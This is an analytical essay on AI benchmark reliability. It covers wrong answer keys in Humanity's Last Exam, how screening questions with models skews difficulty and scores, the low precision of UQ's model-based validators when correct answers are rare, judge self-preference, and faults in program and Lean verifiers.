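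The audit passed 668 questions (27% of HLE) unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The sound share was larger than 27%, because many revisions changed only the author's explanation, which has no effect on scores. An "uncertain" label can mean that the auditors lacked the right specialist or that experts disagreed. Among the questions that did not pass at first, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities were uncertain. In mathematics and biology, the auditors could usually decide about such questions, and they judged more than a third of the answers wrong.

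The models' scores give a better idea of how many questions had faults that mattered. Correcting the exam raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 7.8 points on all the text questions, and by 29.9 points on those whose wording or answer key had changed. If its performance on the others stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the text questions (7.8/29.9). The gains of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also imply 26%. Some of those changes only repaired notation, but some of the uncertain questions probably have wrong answer keys too.

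Wrong answer keys matter more as scores rise. Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools, so it failed 35.3% of the questions. If 15.4% of the keys were wrong and the model matched none of them, wrong keys would account for about 44% of its failures. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%.

Phan and colleagues call this limit the "noise ceiling". To help researchers move on before models reach it, they maintain HLE-Rolling, a version they have corrected for about a year using internal checks and outside feedback. In the September 2026 release, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. The corrections should lower the error rate, but the replacements could raise it again. Models' answers match the keys to the easy questions, so those keys are very likely right, but there is less such evidence for the keys to the harder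 ones.

An earlier clean-up of HLE carried the same risk. The organisers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. This made HLE a better test of knowledge and reasoning, but also removed questions whose answer keys matched an outside source.

Another option is to keep only the best questions. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Cutting the set from 2,500 questions to 1,000 reduces precision only a little. For a model that scores around 50%, the standard error from the choice of questions rises from 1.0 percentage point to 1.6. Wrong answer keys can lower a score by several times that amount.

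### Which of the errors came from screening

Screening is the most likely reason that HLE contained easy questions with wrong keys. One concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts the next words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The question asked what proportion of the drafts is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The usual rule accepts each draft with probability

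min(1, *P*(target) / *P*(draft)),

where the two *P*s are the probabilities that the larger and smaller models give to the drafted word. With identical models the ratio is 1, so every draft passes. The author's key said less than 1, because computer chips can round the two calculations slightly differently.

Another question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and asked where the damage was. Medical textbooks explain that this nerve starts in the midbrain, but the answer key named a different structure. With correct keys, both questions would probably have been too easy to pass the screen.

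Zhai and colleagues' scores suggest that wrong answer keys often let easy questions into HLE. Questions had to be hard for the screening models, but an easy question with a wrong key could look hard because correct answers were marked wrong. Once corrected, the faulty questions should therefore be easier on average than the rest. All seven models in the published comparison scored higher on the corrected questions than on the whole corrected exam. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the corrected questions and 43.3% overall, and Grok 4.1 scored 43.1% and 29.0%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference was less than a percentage point.

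This pattern could have other causes. The auditors used models to suggest and check corrections, which could have moved some answer keys towards answers that models tend to give. Experts could repair only the questions they could solve, so the hardest ones may have stayed in the uncertain group, where any remaining errors would lower the overall score.

The selection formula gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. About 18.6% of HLE's submissions passed the screen. If every question with a wrong answer key passed, and these made up 15.4% of the questions that remained, they would have been about 2.9% of the submissions (15.4% × 18.6%). The same calculation for FutureHouse's 29% gives 5.4%. Screening could therefore have raised a fairly low error rate to the rates the audits found. The real starting rate was probably higher, since human reviewers checked the questions after the screen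 and presumably caught some of the errors.

FutureHouse blamed the incentives behind HLE, since a misleading question could win a prize just as a deep one could. Metacelsus, a forum user, made the same complaint in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, citing an HLE question that asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and calculations suggest that it would not be a gas at room temperature. Screening encourages people to write such questions, as well as selecting for them, because writers can keep adjusting the wording until the models fail.

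Other faults have little to do with screening. The models never saw the authors' explanations, so screening did not directly select for bad ones. It also did not cause reviewers to approve answers they had not fully checked, although it gave them a batch with more errors to catch. Auditors could measure how much screening contributed to the error rate by checking a random sample of the original submissions, including those the screen rejected. If the error rate in that sample were already 15%, screening would not be the main cause.

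### One failed attempt is weak evidence

The Leipzig benchmark shows how much the result of screening depends on the number of attempts. Forty-nine mathematicians wrote its 100 questions in April and May 2026, mostly during a three-day workshop at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. One question is how many orderings of 20 numbers avoid two given patterns and have exactly 30 pairs out of order. Every answer had to be unique and hard to guess, and contributors could rely only on published research.

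Five models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a version of Grok) attempted each question once, without web search or code execution. The organisers accepted a question only if at most three models answered it correctly. They then tested the accepted questions in four stages.

| Results dated (2026) | Models | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Not yet solved by any model |
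|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | The five screening models and their predecessors | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June | GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September | Seven newer models, two of them in two modes | 1 | 91 | 1 |

The number of unsolved questions fell from 41 to 16 because the test was repeated on three of the same models. GPT-5.5 failed 56 of the 100 questions in its single attempt, then solved 75 of the 100 at least once in 20 attempts, so it could sometimes answer at least 31 of the questions it had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 13 solved questions to 44, and it solved 19 of those 44 in three or fewer of the 20 attempts.

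A question that a model solves 15% of the time has an 85% chance of passing the filter if the model gets one attempt, but only a 4% chance if it gets 20 independent attempts.

Some failures also had nothing to do with mathematics. In the 20-attempt stage, GPT-5.5 gave no answer in 31% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 58%. Scores also depend on the tools a model has. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 68 questions when it could search the web but not run code, partly because it used up its budget on repeated searches. It solved 90 when it could run code and had a higher effort setting.

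Stump and colleagues warn that the four stages are not directly comparable, because the models, tools and numbers of attempts all changed. By September the questions had also been public for about three months, and some of the research behind them had probably entered newer models' training data. A stronger model does not always make up for fewer attempts. Four questions went unsolved in September, although weaker models had solved two of them in May, with 20 attempts each.

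A single success is also weak evidence that a model can reliably answer a question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant of a question. A screen that rejects a question after one correct answer can therefore discard questions that the model often gets wrong.

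Testing the model on each question several times gives a better estimate of difficulty. But if the builder rejects every question that the model solves even once, more attempts strengthen the selection effect, because they remove more of the sound questions and leave in the questions with wrong answer keys.

The Leipzig corrections illustrate how wrong answer keys can become concentrated among the questions that models fail. A review by language models flagged 16 possible errors, after which the authors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three. During the later tests, authors corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. If these four keys had stayed wrong and no model had matched them, five or six questions would have seemed unsolved in June instead of two, including the four with wrong keys. The error rate would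 have been 4% across the benchmark but at least 67% among the questions that seemed unsolved.

The organisers guarded against this by asking authors to re-examine every question that no model had solved by June. Their acceptance rule also helped. In the first stage, 59 of the 100 questions were answered correctly by at least one model, which independently supports their answer keys. HLE rejected any exact-answer question that even one model got right, so its screening gave the remaining keys no such support.

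Like HLE, FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of mathematics problems with known answers, contained many errors. Stump and colleagues report that Epoch AI reviewed the 350 problems in Tiers 1 to 4, and an AI-assisted check flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the problems. It revised 135 and removed 12.

These reviews could introduce their own bias if they examine only the questions that models fail. They would miss any wrong answer key that a model happens to match, and their corrections would tend to favour the models used in the review. Experts could measure how often this happens by checking a random sample of the questions that models were marked as answering correctly.

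### A handicap for the model that did the screening

Screening questions with a model can make that model look worse than an equally good rival. Suppose models A and B can both solve 40 of 100 questions. Each can also solve 20 that the other can't, and neither can solve the last 20. Both would score 60%. If the builder rejects every question that A solves, 40 questions remain. B can solve 20 of them and A none, so B now scores 50% and A scores zero.

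In practice, model A would score above zero, because a model that failed a question once may solve it the next time. OpenAI's o1 helped to screen HLE and still scored 8.0% on the finished exam. Some of that score came from multiple-choice questions, for which the screen was looser. The more a model's answers vary between attempts, the less the screening lowers its score.

Phan and colleagues' first results fit this explanation but do not establish it. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which were not used in the screening, scored 8.5% and 13.4% on the text questions. Since o3-mini is smaller than o1, a handicap from screening could explain why o1 did worse. But o3-mini was also newer, and its training may have suited the questions, many of which are mathematical. A cleaner test would be to screen the same pool of questions twice, once with each of two models, and then run both models on both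 sets. If screening causes a handicap, each model should do relatively worse on the set it was used to screen.

Screening with several models spreads the handicap among them, but perhaps not equally. Under HLE's rule for exact-answer questions, the strongest screening model probably lost the most questions that it could have solved. Leipzig's rule is fairer because it rejected a question only if at least four of the five models solved it, so each rejection disadvantaged nearly all of them.

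The handicap matters less once newer models replace those used for screening, but it may still partly affect their successors. If a company's models keep the same strengths from one generation to the next, removing the questions that one model could solve also removes questions that would have suited the next. Benchmark builders can reduce the problem by naming the screening models and reporting their scores separately.

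### Questions too hard to rank anyone

A question that every model fails adds nothing to anyone's score, so it cannot affect their ranking. Neither can one that every model solves. To see how much a question helps, give each model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *p* be the share of models that are correct. The average of these marks is *p*. Because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the average of their squares is also *p*, so their variance, a measure of how much they differ, is

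*p* − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

This is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the models are correct.

Counting pairs of models gives the same result. If *k* of *m* models solve a question, it separates *k*(*m* − *k*) pairs, which equals *m*²*p*(1 − *p*). Nine models form 36 pairs. A question that four of them solve separates 20 pairs, a question that one solves separates 8, and a question that none solves separates no pairs.

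In Leipzig's September test, all nine configurations solved the same 31 questions and all nine failed another four, so only the other 65 helped to rank them. In the first stage, 41 questions had been too hard for every model, but most of these became useful for comparing models as the models improved. A builder who wants a benchmark to last therefore has a reason to include questions that every current model fails, even though they don't help to rank those models.

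The same reasoning explains why wrong answer keys can distort scores more than rankings. When no model matches a wrong key, every model that gave the correct answer loses a mark. If questions with such keys make up a share *w* of the exam and are no easier or harder than the rest, a model that deserves a score of *s* receives about (1 − *w*)*s*. Every score falls and the gaps between models shrink, but their order stays the same. In Zhai and colleagues' results, correcting HLE raised the seven models' scores by about 8 to 12 points without reversing the order of any two, although it narrowed Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9.

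Questions that every model fails are the most likely to be faulty. A builder who only wants to rank current models can set them aside until experts have rechecked them, without changing the ranking. The builder of a benchmark of open questions can't do this, because those are the questions the benchmark is meant to contain.

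## How an answer is judged when nobody holds the answer key

A model that can't answer a question may still recognise a wrong answer to it. UQ relies on this because experts cannot read every reply. Nie and colleagues tested the idea on 500 HLE questions, none of them multiple-choice. From o3-mini to o4-mini to o3, OpenAI's models improved faster at judging other models' answers than at answering the questions themselves. The strongest of them, o3, answered 20% of the questions correctly, and 65% of its verdicts were right when it judged other models' answers without seeing the key.

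The two percentages are not comparable, because a random guess at the answer to a hard question is almost never right, while a random yes-or-no verdict is right half the time. If the other models answered no better than o3, at least 80% of their answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been right at least 80% of the time.

A fairer test of the premise is whether a judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. In a later experiment, Nie and colleagues asked o3 whether each answer was correct. Their results imply that it accepted 78% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones, so it could distinguish them to some extent, but far too unreliably to mark an exam.

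### Three stages with three votes each

UQ's default validator, which tries to rule out wrong answers, uses o3 throughout and has three stages:

1. The model infers from the answer what question it addresses, then compares that with the real question.
2. It looks for factual mistakes, arithmetic errors and faulty logic.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

Each of the three stages runs three times. An answer moves on only if all three verdicts are favourable, so it needs nine favourable verdicts to pass.

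The first stage is meant to catch answers that correctly solve an easier version of the problem, a fault that a careful reader could miss by reading only the proof. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports mathematicians' feedback on AI answers to 33 problems, most of them open problems from researchers. Two of the answers had this fault.

Faults of the second kind can be hard to find in AI-written mathematics. Abouzaid and colleagues report that First Proof's referees found AI solutions often covered the routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly. Some solutions cited papers for results that the papers did not contain. UQ's validator is poorly equipped to catch bad citations because it relies on a reasoning model that isn't built to search the web. Nie and colleagues found citations to nonexistent papers in many of the wrong answers it accepted.

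### The test on questions with known answers

Nie and colleagues measured their validators' precision and recall on about 500 answers that five models wrote to HLE questions. Roughly 13% of the answers were correct. The last row of the table is a calculation added for comparison.

| Validator | Verdicts that were right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked once | 21.6% | 13.3% | 90.8% |
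| o3, asked once | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3, asked five times with a fuller prompt, all votes yes | 83.8% | 26.5% | 13.8% |
| o3, three stages (UQ's default) | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% |
| Reject every answer | 87% | none accepted | 0% |

Rejecting every answer would have given the right verdict more often than any of the 43 validators that Nie and colleagues report. The share of right verdicts is therefore a poor guide to a validator's usefulness, and precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked once, accepted 445 of 500 answers, including 386 of the 435 wrong ones, so an answer it accepted was barely more likely to be correct than one picked at random from the 500. The most precise validator accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were correct, and missed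 the other 49 correct answers.

Making a validator stricter did not always make it more precise. When Nie and colleagues extended the o3 pipeline from three repetitions to five, precision fell from 31% to 26% and recall from 34% to 25%. Adding judges did not always help either. A majority vote of five models had a precision of 18%, compared with 22% for o3 alone with the same prompt.

The 40% figure is also uncertain because, with only 40 accepted answers, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 55%. The validator was also the best of 43 on the questions used to compare them, and the top result in such a comparison tends to look better than it is. However, experts later disagreed with 15.4% of HLE's answer keys, so some of the 24 accepted answers that counted as wrong may have been right, which would make 40% too low.

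### What happens when correct answers are rarer

A validator's precision depends on how many of the answers it receives are correct. Let *b* be that share, *r* the recall, and *f* the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the validator accepts. Then

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The published figures for the default validator are consistent with it accepting 22 of 64 correct answers and 49 of 432 wrong ones. That gives a recall of 34% and a false-positive rate of about 11%.

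Suppose only 2% of answers to open questions are correct. Among 1,000 answers, the validator would accept about 7 of the 20 correct ones and 111 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 7 of the 118 accepted answers would be correct, a precision of about 6%.

| Share of answers that are correct | Precision of the default validator | Precision when o3 and Gemini must both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 31% | 40% |
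| 5% | 14% | 19% |
| 2% | 6% | 8% |
| 1% | 3% | 4% |

The validator saves experts time even though only 6% of the answers it accepts are correct. Experts would read about 17 answers for each correct one they found, compared with 50 without the validator, but they would never see two-thirds of the correct answers. For half the accepted answers to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 11% to 0.7%.

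These error rates come from HLE, whereas UQ's answers are often long arguments with no short final result. Nie and colleagues argue that the validators transfer well because the pattern of right and wrong verdicts was similar on their 30 forum questions with known answers. But 30 questions are too few to estimate a false-positive rate precisely.

The validator seems to behave differently on UQ. Four of the five models in the HLE test also answered all 500 UQ questions, and the validator accepted 100 of their 2,000 answers, or 5%, compared with 14% on HLE. Even if every accepted UQ answer was wrong, the false-positive rate was about 5%, not 11%. If 2% of the answers were correct and recall was still 34%, precision would be about 14%. However, the validator may also accept a smaller share of the correct answers on UQ, which would make precision lower.

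A small check by human reviewers gives more direct evidence. Four models each answered 25 UQ questions, and the reviewers judged only one of the 100 answers correct. The validator accepted that answer and two wrong ones. Nie and colleagues emphasise that the reviewers and the validator agreed on 92% to 100% of each model's answers. But nearly all of this agreement was on rejecting wrong answers, so a validator that rejected everything would have agreed with the reviewers about as often. The more useful result is that correct answers may be even rarer than 2%, though a single correct answer is weak evidence for this.

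### What people found among the accepted answers

UQ's website shows the models' answers with the validator's verdicts, and visitors can rate an answer's correctness and say how confident they are. Nie and colleagues also asked experts and some of the people who had posted the questions to check answers that passed the validator.

| Model | Accepted by the validator | Checked by people | Found correct |
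|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answers from several models could be accepted for the same question, so the accepted answers cover 144 questions. People checked answers to 91 of these questions and found a correct one for 10, or 11%. Six of the ten questions were in mathematics, and the others were about physics, statistics, programming and old computers. In the diamond subset, people checked three accepted answers and found none correct.

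The 11% can't be extended to all 144 questions, because the checked answers were not a random sample. Nie and colleagues point out that it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so wrong answers were more likely to get a verdict. The share for all 144 would be 7% (10 questions) if none of the 53 unchecked questions had a correct answer, and 44% (63 questions) if all of them did. The true share is probably much nearer 7%.

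An answer that nobody has confirmed may still be correct. When UQ's validator accepts an answer, UQ marks it "Needs Human Verification" if people have not settled whether it is correct and "Failed Human Verification" if they have rejected it. One of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures was on a question about reading a number's decimal digits in another base. The validator accepted its reply, which called the question a famous open problem, but people rejected it. The validator also accepted o3-pro's reply about "hyper" algebraic numbers.

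The leaderboard does not make this distinction as clearly. In June 2026, ten months after the launch, UQ still listed ten solved questions. GPT-5 had the most accepted answers, 88, but no confirmed ones. The site ranks models by confirmed answers, so GPT-5 was sixth, behind DeepSeek-R1, which had 11 accepted answers and one confirmed. GPT-5's page on UQ said that it "has not solved any questions", which a reader could easily take to mean that people had checked its answers and found them wrong.

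If 11% of accepted answers are correct, the chance that none of 88 is correct is less than 1 in 20,000. So either GPT-5's accepted answers were much worse than those of earlier models, or people had checked few of them. The second explanation is more plausible, since the number of solved questions had not changed.

Nie and colleagues had hoped that public credit and the site's value for teaching would attract reviewers, and they expected more of the early visitors to be AI enthusiasts than specialists. Experts still have to review the answers, though the validator was meant to reduce the effort this takes.

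### Why the number of accepted answers cannot rank the models

Counting the answers a validator accepts is an unreliable way to compare models, even when few answers have been confirmed. Nie and colleagues tested this by ranking five models on HLE with each of six validators. Four of the five models came first under at least one validator, and only the default o3 pipeline gave the same order as the answer key.

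A weaker model can have a higher pass rate than a stronger one. Suppose model A answers 4% of the questions correctly and model B 2%, and the validator accepts 34% of correct answers from either. If the validator also accepts 5% of A's wrong answers and 10% of B's, because B writes more persuasively, about 6% of A's answers pass and 10% of B's. When correct answers are rare, a model's pass rate mostly measures how often the validator accepts its wrong answers.

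One reason for such differences is that a judge may favour answers from its own developer's models. In Nie and colleagues' test, Gemini especially overrated its own answers, OpenAI's reasoning models overrated one another's, and Claude overrated answers from all the models. Ratings were compared with the answer key, so Gemini's high ratings of its own answers were not simply due to their quality. The three-stage o3 pipeline removed most of this bias on HLE.

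Other studies disagree about how common the bias is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked eight answers to medical questions and placed those from their own family 1.27 positions higher than other judges did. Most judges still favoured their own answers when the researchers removed the marking criteria. In translation, *M-GATE* (2026) found a clear preference only in the judge from Google. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) summarises earlier research in which the bias shrank after allowing for the quality of the answers. In one of those studies, which used pairs of equally good answers, eight of 20 judges favoured their own and nine favoured the other.

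A benchmark builder cannot assume that a particular judge is biased or unbiased. Comparing several judges' scores, as *M-GATE* does, helps but misses any bias that all the judges share. A shared bias would show up against an answer key, which a benchmark of open questions doesn't have.

UQ's human checks weakly suggest that some bias remained. People confirmed 7 of the 85 answers they checked from OpenAI's models (8%) and 4 of the 21 from other developers' models (19%). An OpenAI validator that was more lenient towards OpenAI's models would produce this kind of gap. But the numbers are small, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and people did not choose the answers at random.

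### Newer models as judges

The judges in UQ date from 2025, and newer ones seem much better, at least on mathematical proofs. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes and checks proofs for research problems. In 18 projects, a checker based on GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214 attempted proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. If these cases are typical, the checker's precision is very likely above 80%. These figures don't measure recall, since the checker could have rejected dozens of correct proofs and still have the same record.

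*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) tested older models on lemmas from new mathematics papers. Each model judged its own proofs and accepted 7% to 12% of them. Mathematicians reviewed 44 accepted proofs and confirmed 67% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 80% of DeepSeek-R1's and 83% of GPT-5's. So roughly 2% of all proofs were wrong but accepted, far below the 11% false-positive rate of UQ's validator on HLE.

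The task may explain part of this gap. The lemmas already had proofs in the papers, and the models had to write theirs in numbered steps and identify every known theorem they used. A 2% false-positive rate would still be a problem for harder questions. If only 2% of answers were correct, about half of the accepted answers would be wrong, even if the judge accepted every correct one.

A second model can make the verdicts stricter, but it adds little if it approves nearly everything. To build their benchmark, Peyronnet and colleagues needed lemmas that included every necessary definition. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 254 lemmas, and GPT-5 rechecked those and approved 183. People agreed with all 183, but found that 17 of the 71 rejected lemmas were also fine. When the roles were reversed, Gemini approved 293 of the 296 lemmas that GPT-5 had prepared.

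The share of correct answers in a test can also make a judge look better than it would be in use. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) tests a method that scores a solution by how much it helps a model answer related questions with known answers. The method ranked solutions to research-level problems better than the other validators tested, but each problem came with four correct and five incorrect solutions. With that mix, even UQ's default validator would have a precision of about 71% if its HLE error rates held. The method also needs an expert to write the related questions, and the researchers paid about $600 for each problem and its variants.

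*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) differs from UQ in its priority, which is to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while losing very few correct ones. One step identifies possible errors and another checks whether they are real, much as Marro and colleagues separate a critic's claim from the ruling on it. This approach suits open problems where a correct answer is so valuable that losing it is worse than reading several wrong ones.

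Cheaper judges remain risky. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) tested three smaller or more affordable models as judges of proofs and rejected them because they were too inaccurate or favoured certain models' work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. On competition problems, small models were at most about 10% less accurate than leading ones, though up to 25% less consistent, and a set of specialised prompts closed much of the gap. But competition proofs are shorter and more standard than research proofs, and the right prompts are hard to find without an answer key to test them against.

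### When a program checks the answer

A program that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a correct checker for Hadamard matrices, has a precision of 100%, however rare correct answers are. But a program can also have faults that make it accept wrong answers or reject correct ones.

A verifier that rejects correct solutions makes models look worse than they are. One problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems asked for a surface with many singularities, points where it is not smooth, such as the tip of a cone. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the verifier could not yet handle one of the methods the problem described. In July it withdrew this problem and one other because of their verifiers. The other asked for an algorithm to decide whether a knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once. In September it dropped a third problem because the smallest counterexample might be too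 large for the verifier to check.

Mistakes like these are hard to notice from the results. On a problem nobody has solved, a wrongly rejected solution looks like one more failure, and few people would examine it closely.

HorizonMath's closed forms carry the opposite risk, because a formula can match a known value to 20 digits without being exact. Some near matches have a mathematical cause. Number theory explains why e^(π√163) differs from a whole number by less than one part in 10²⁹. A test that compared them to only 20 digits would wrongly accept that whole number as the exact value. Comparing more digits, where more are available, is an easy precaution.

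HorizonMath also has a base-rate problem, because a language model decides whether a formula breaks the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, solved 10 problems and gave another 50 matching answers that Wang and colleagues rejected for breaking the rules. If the model checking the rules had missed one in ten of those rejected answers, 5 of the 15 apparent solutions would have been invalid. While there are only a few solutions, experts can remove this risk by checking them, as they did for the open problems.

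Lean checks that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement it proves matches the original conjecture. In a conjecture included in OEIS Open, Neil Sloane proposed in 2016 that a sequence in the encyclopedia matches one in another author's figure, apart from a shift in numbering. According to Adamczewski's summary of the accepted proof, the formal version defines the second sequence as a copy of the first. The model therefore only had to prove that a sequence equals itself, which cost $3. The proof is valid, but it does not appear to settle whether Sloane was right.

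Other formal statements may match part of the text but miss its point. Two of the solved problems, based on conjectures by Zhi-Wei Sun, require only a proof that the conjecture would imply famous ones, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Models proved both implications for $3 to $4 each, without settling any of the conjectures.

Rechecking the proofs with different software can find some defects. Comparator exposed five defective statements, about 3% of those Claude Opus 4.8 had apparently solved. But a program can only compare one formal statement with another. A person or a model has to decide whether a statement means what the mathematician meant, and the model's judgement can also be wrong.

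Adamczewski reasonably argues that misformalised statements are unlikely to favour one model much over another, so the benchmark can still compare models. But these statements matter more when counting how many conjectures AI has settled. If 10 of the 492 statements were trivial by mistake and Claude Opus 4.8 proved them all, they would make up 2% of the benchmark but 7% of the model's 147 solutions. The effect is greater on harder benchmarks. In the main run of FrontierMath Erdős, one faulty statement among GPT-6 Astra's two solutions would have made up half its score.

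## What the demand for objective answers leaves out

Benchmark builders need answers that a marker can call right or wrong, but this requirement changes which questions they can include. The effect is easy to see in UQ because Nie and colleagues published the number of questions from each subject area at every stage.

### The subjects that UQ lost

| Category | Left after the rules | Left after the model filter | Share the filter kept | Final set |
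|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 21,344 (63.0%) | 6,167 (80.3%) | 28.9% | 395 |
| Technology | 8,994 (26.5%) | 152 (2.0%) | 1.7% | 52 |
| Life & Arts | 2,922 (8.6%) | 1,330 (17.3%) | 45.5% | 35 |
| Culture & Recreation | 394 (1.2%) | 27 (0.4%) | 6.9% | 16 |
| Business | 245 (0.7%) | 8 (0.1%) | 3.3% | 2 |

Technology questions fell from more than a quarter of the total before the model filter to 2% after it, while science questions, which include mathematics, rose from 63% to 80%. The final selection restored some of the balance by taking about a third of the remaining technology questions and only 6% of the science ones.

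The filter kept a larger share of questions from Life & Arts than from any other category, so it did not simply favour science. All 35 Life & Arts questions in the final set come from the Science Fiction & Fantasy site, where people often ask for the title of a half-remembered story. Such a question has one right answer, which GPT-4o is unlikely to guess.

Technology questions could have failed for several reasons. People who ask about a faulty program often leave out details of their setup, which makes the question unclear. A specialist with the same equipment could often find the fault, so o4-mini may have put expert solvability above the 70% limit. The test of objectivity may also have been too strict. Nie and colleagues prompt o4-mini to reject questions with subjective answers and give "asking for reasons" as an example, which goes further than their rule against "why" in titles. Someone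 who asks why a program crashes is asking for a reason, but a programmer can test the answer by changing the faulty line.

The published totals don't show which of these reasons mattered most. Nie and colleagues could show this by using the ratings they already have to count failures by criterion and subject.

The 45 sites with no questions in the final set include Law, Academia, Code Review, Electrical Engineering, Astronomy and Chess. The demand for objective answers probably explains some of these absences. On Code Review, people post working code and ask how to improve it, so many different replies can be good. A lawyer's answer to a new kind of case may be open to debate, and o4-mini has to reject any question whose answer markers could not judge without debate. Questions about astronomy and chess often have definite answers, so those sites may instead have had too few old, popular questions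 without replies. Electrical Engineering may have lost questions because of the ban on images, since its users often post circuit diagrams.

Nie and colleagues accept that UQ leans towards science and mathematics, which they attribute to how people use Stack Exchange and to their own filters.

### A mathematical question that still needs judgement

Choosing mathematics questions does not guarantee objective answers. In the most popular question in UQ, *A proof of dim(R[T])=dim(R)+1 without prime ideals?* (2013), the person asking wants a particular kind of proof of a theorem that mathematicians proved long ago.

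The theorem concerns commutative rings, which are collections of things one can add, subtract and multiply much like whole numbers. Every ring has a *Krull dimension*, which measures its size in a geometric sense. The polynomials in three variables with real coefficients, for example, have dimension 3. The dimension is usually defined as the number of steps in the longest chain of prime ideals, which are subsets of the ring that generalise prime numbers. By the theorem, adding a new variable *T* to any of a large class of rings, called Noetherian, raises the dimension by exactly 1.

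In 2005 Thierry Coquand and Henri Lombardi published a description of the dimension that uses equations instead of prime ideals. A ring has dimension 0 or less if, for every element *x*, there are a whole number *m* and an element *a* such that

*x*^*m* (1 + *ax*) = 0.

The real numbers pass this test, because *a* = −1/*x* works whenever *x* is not 0, and *m* = 1 works when *x* is 0. The whole numbers fail it at *x* = 2, because 1 + 2*a* is odd and can't be 0, so their dimension is greater than 0. Longer equations of the same kind test for higher dimensions.

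The question is whether Coquand and Lombardi's description can give a valid proof of the theorem that avoids the definition by prime ideals. The theorem is already known, so an answer is valuable only for its method. The description already gives a short proof for a narrower class of rings, which the person asking thought could be useful in introductory geometry courses.

Markers could disagree about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply meets these terms. The reply first uses a chain of prime ideals to prove the easier half of the theorem, that the dimension rises by at least 1. A strict marker would say that this breaks the terms, but a lenient one could point out that the question describes this half as easy and is really about the other half. UQ's validator rejected the reply, along with those of seven other models, and had not yet judged a ninth.

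A proof could also cite a theorem whose proof relies on prime ideals. Lean could confirm that the argument was valid, but somebody would first have to decide what counts as using prime ideals.

People had made many such judgements before UQ existed. According to a note in the question, users had posted 20 answers, all since deleted, presumably because they missed the point. UQ accepts only questions with no answers, and this one qualified because the failed attempts were no longer visible. Brandenburg, who wrote the question, also posted it on MathOverflow, with a warning that it was not a request for just any proof of the formula.

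The one answer remaining in a later copy of the original forum page uses the right description and avoids prime ideals, but it is wrong. One step requires some power of a polynomial's leading coefficient to be a multiple of the polynomial. This fails for 2*T* + 1, because every multiple of it except 0 contains *T*, and no power of 2 does. Anyone who knows school algebra can reject this answer, whereas experts could argue about Gemini's use of prime ideals even if the rest of its proof were perfect.

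### Importance and checkability in Epoch AI's problems

Epoch AI avoids such arguments in FrontierMath: Open Problems by accepting only solutions that a program can check. It acknowledges that this requirement gives the problems a "constructive bent" and excludes many important questions, and that AI may turn out to be especially good at the kind of problem that remains.

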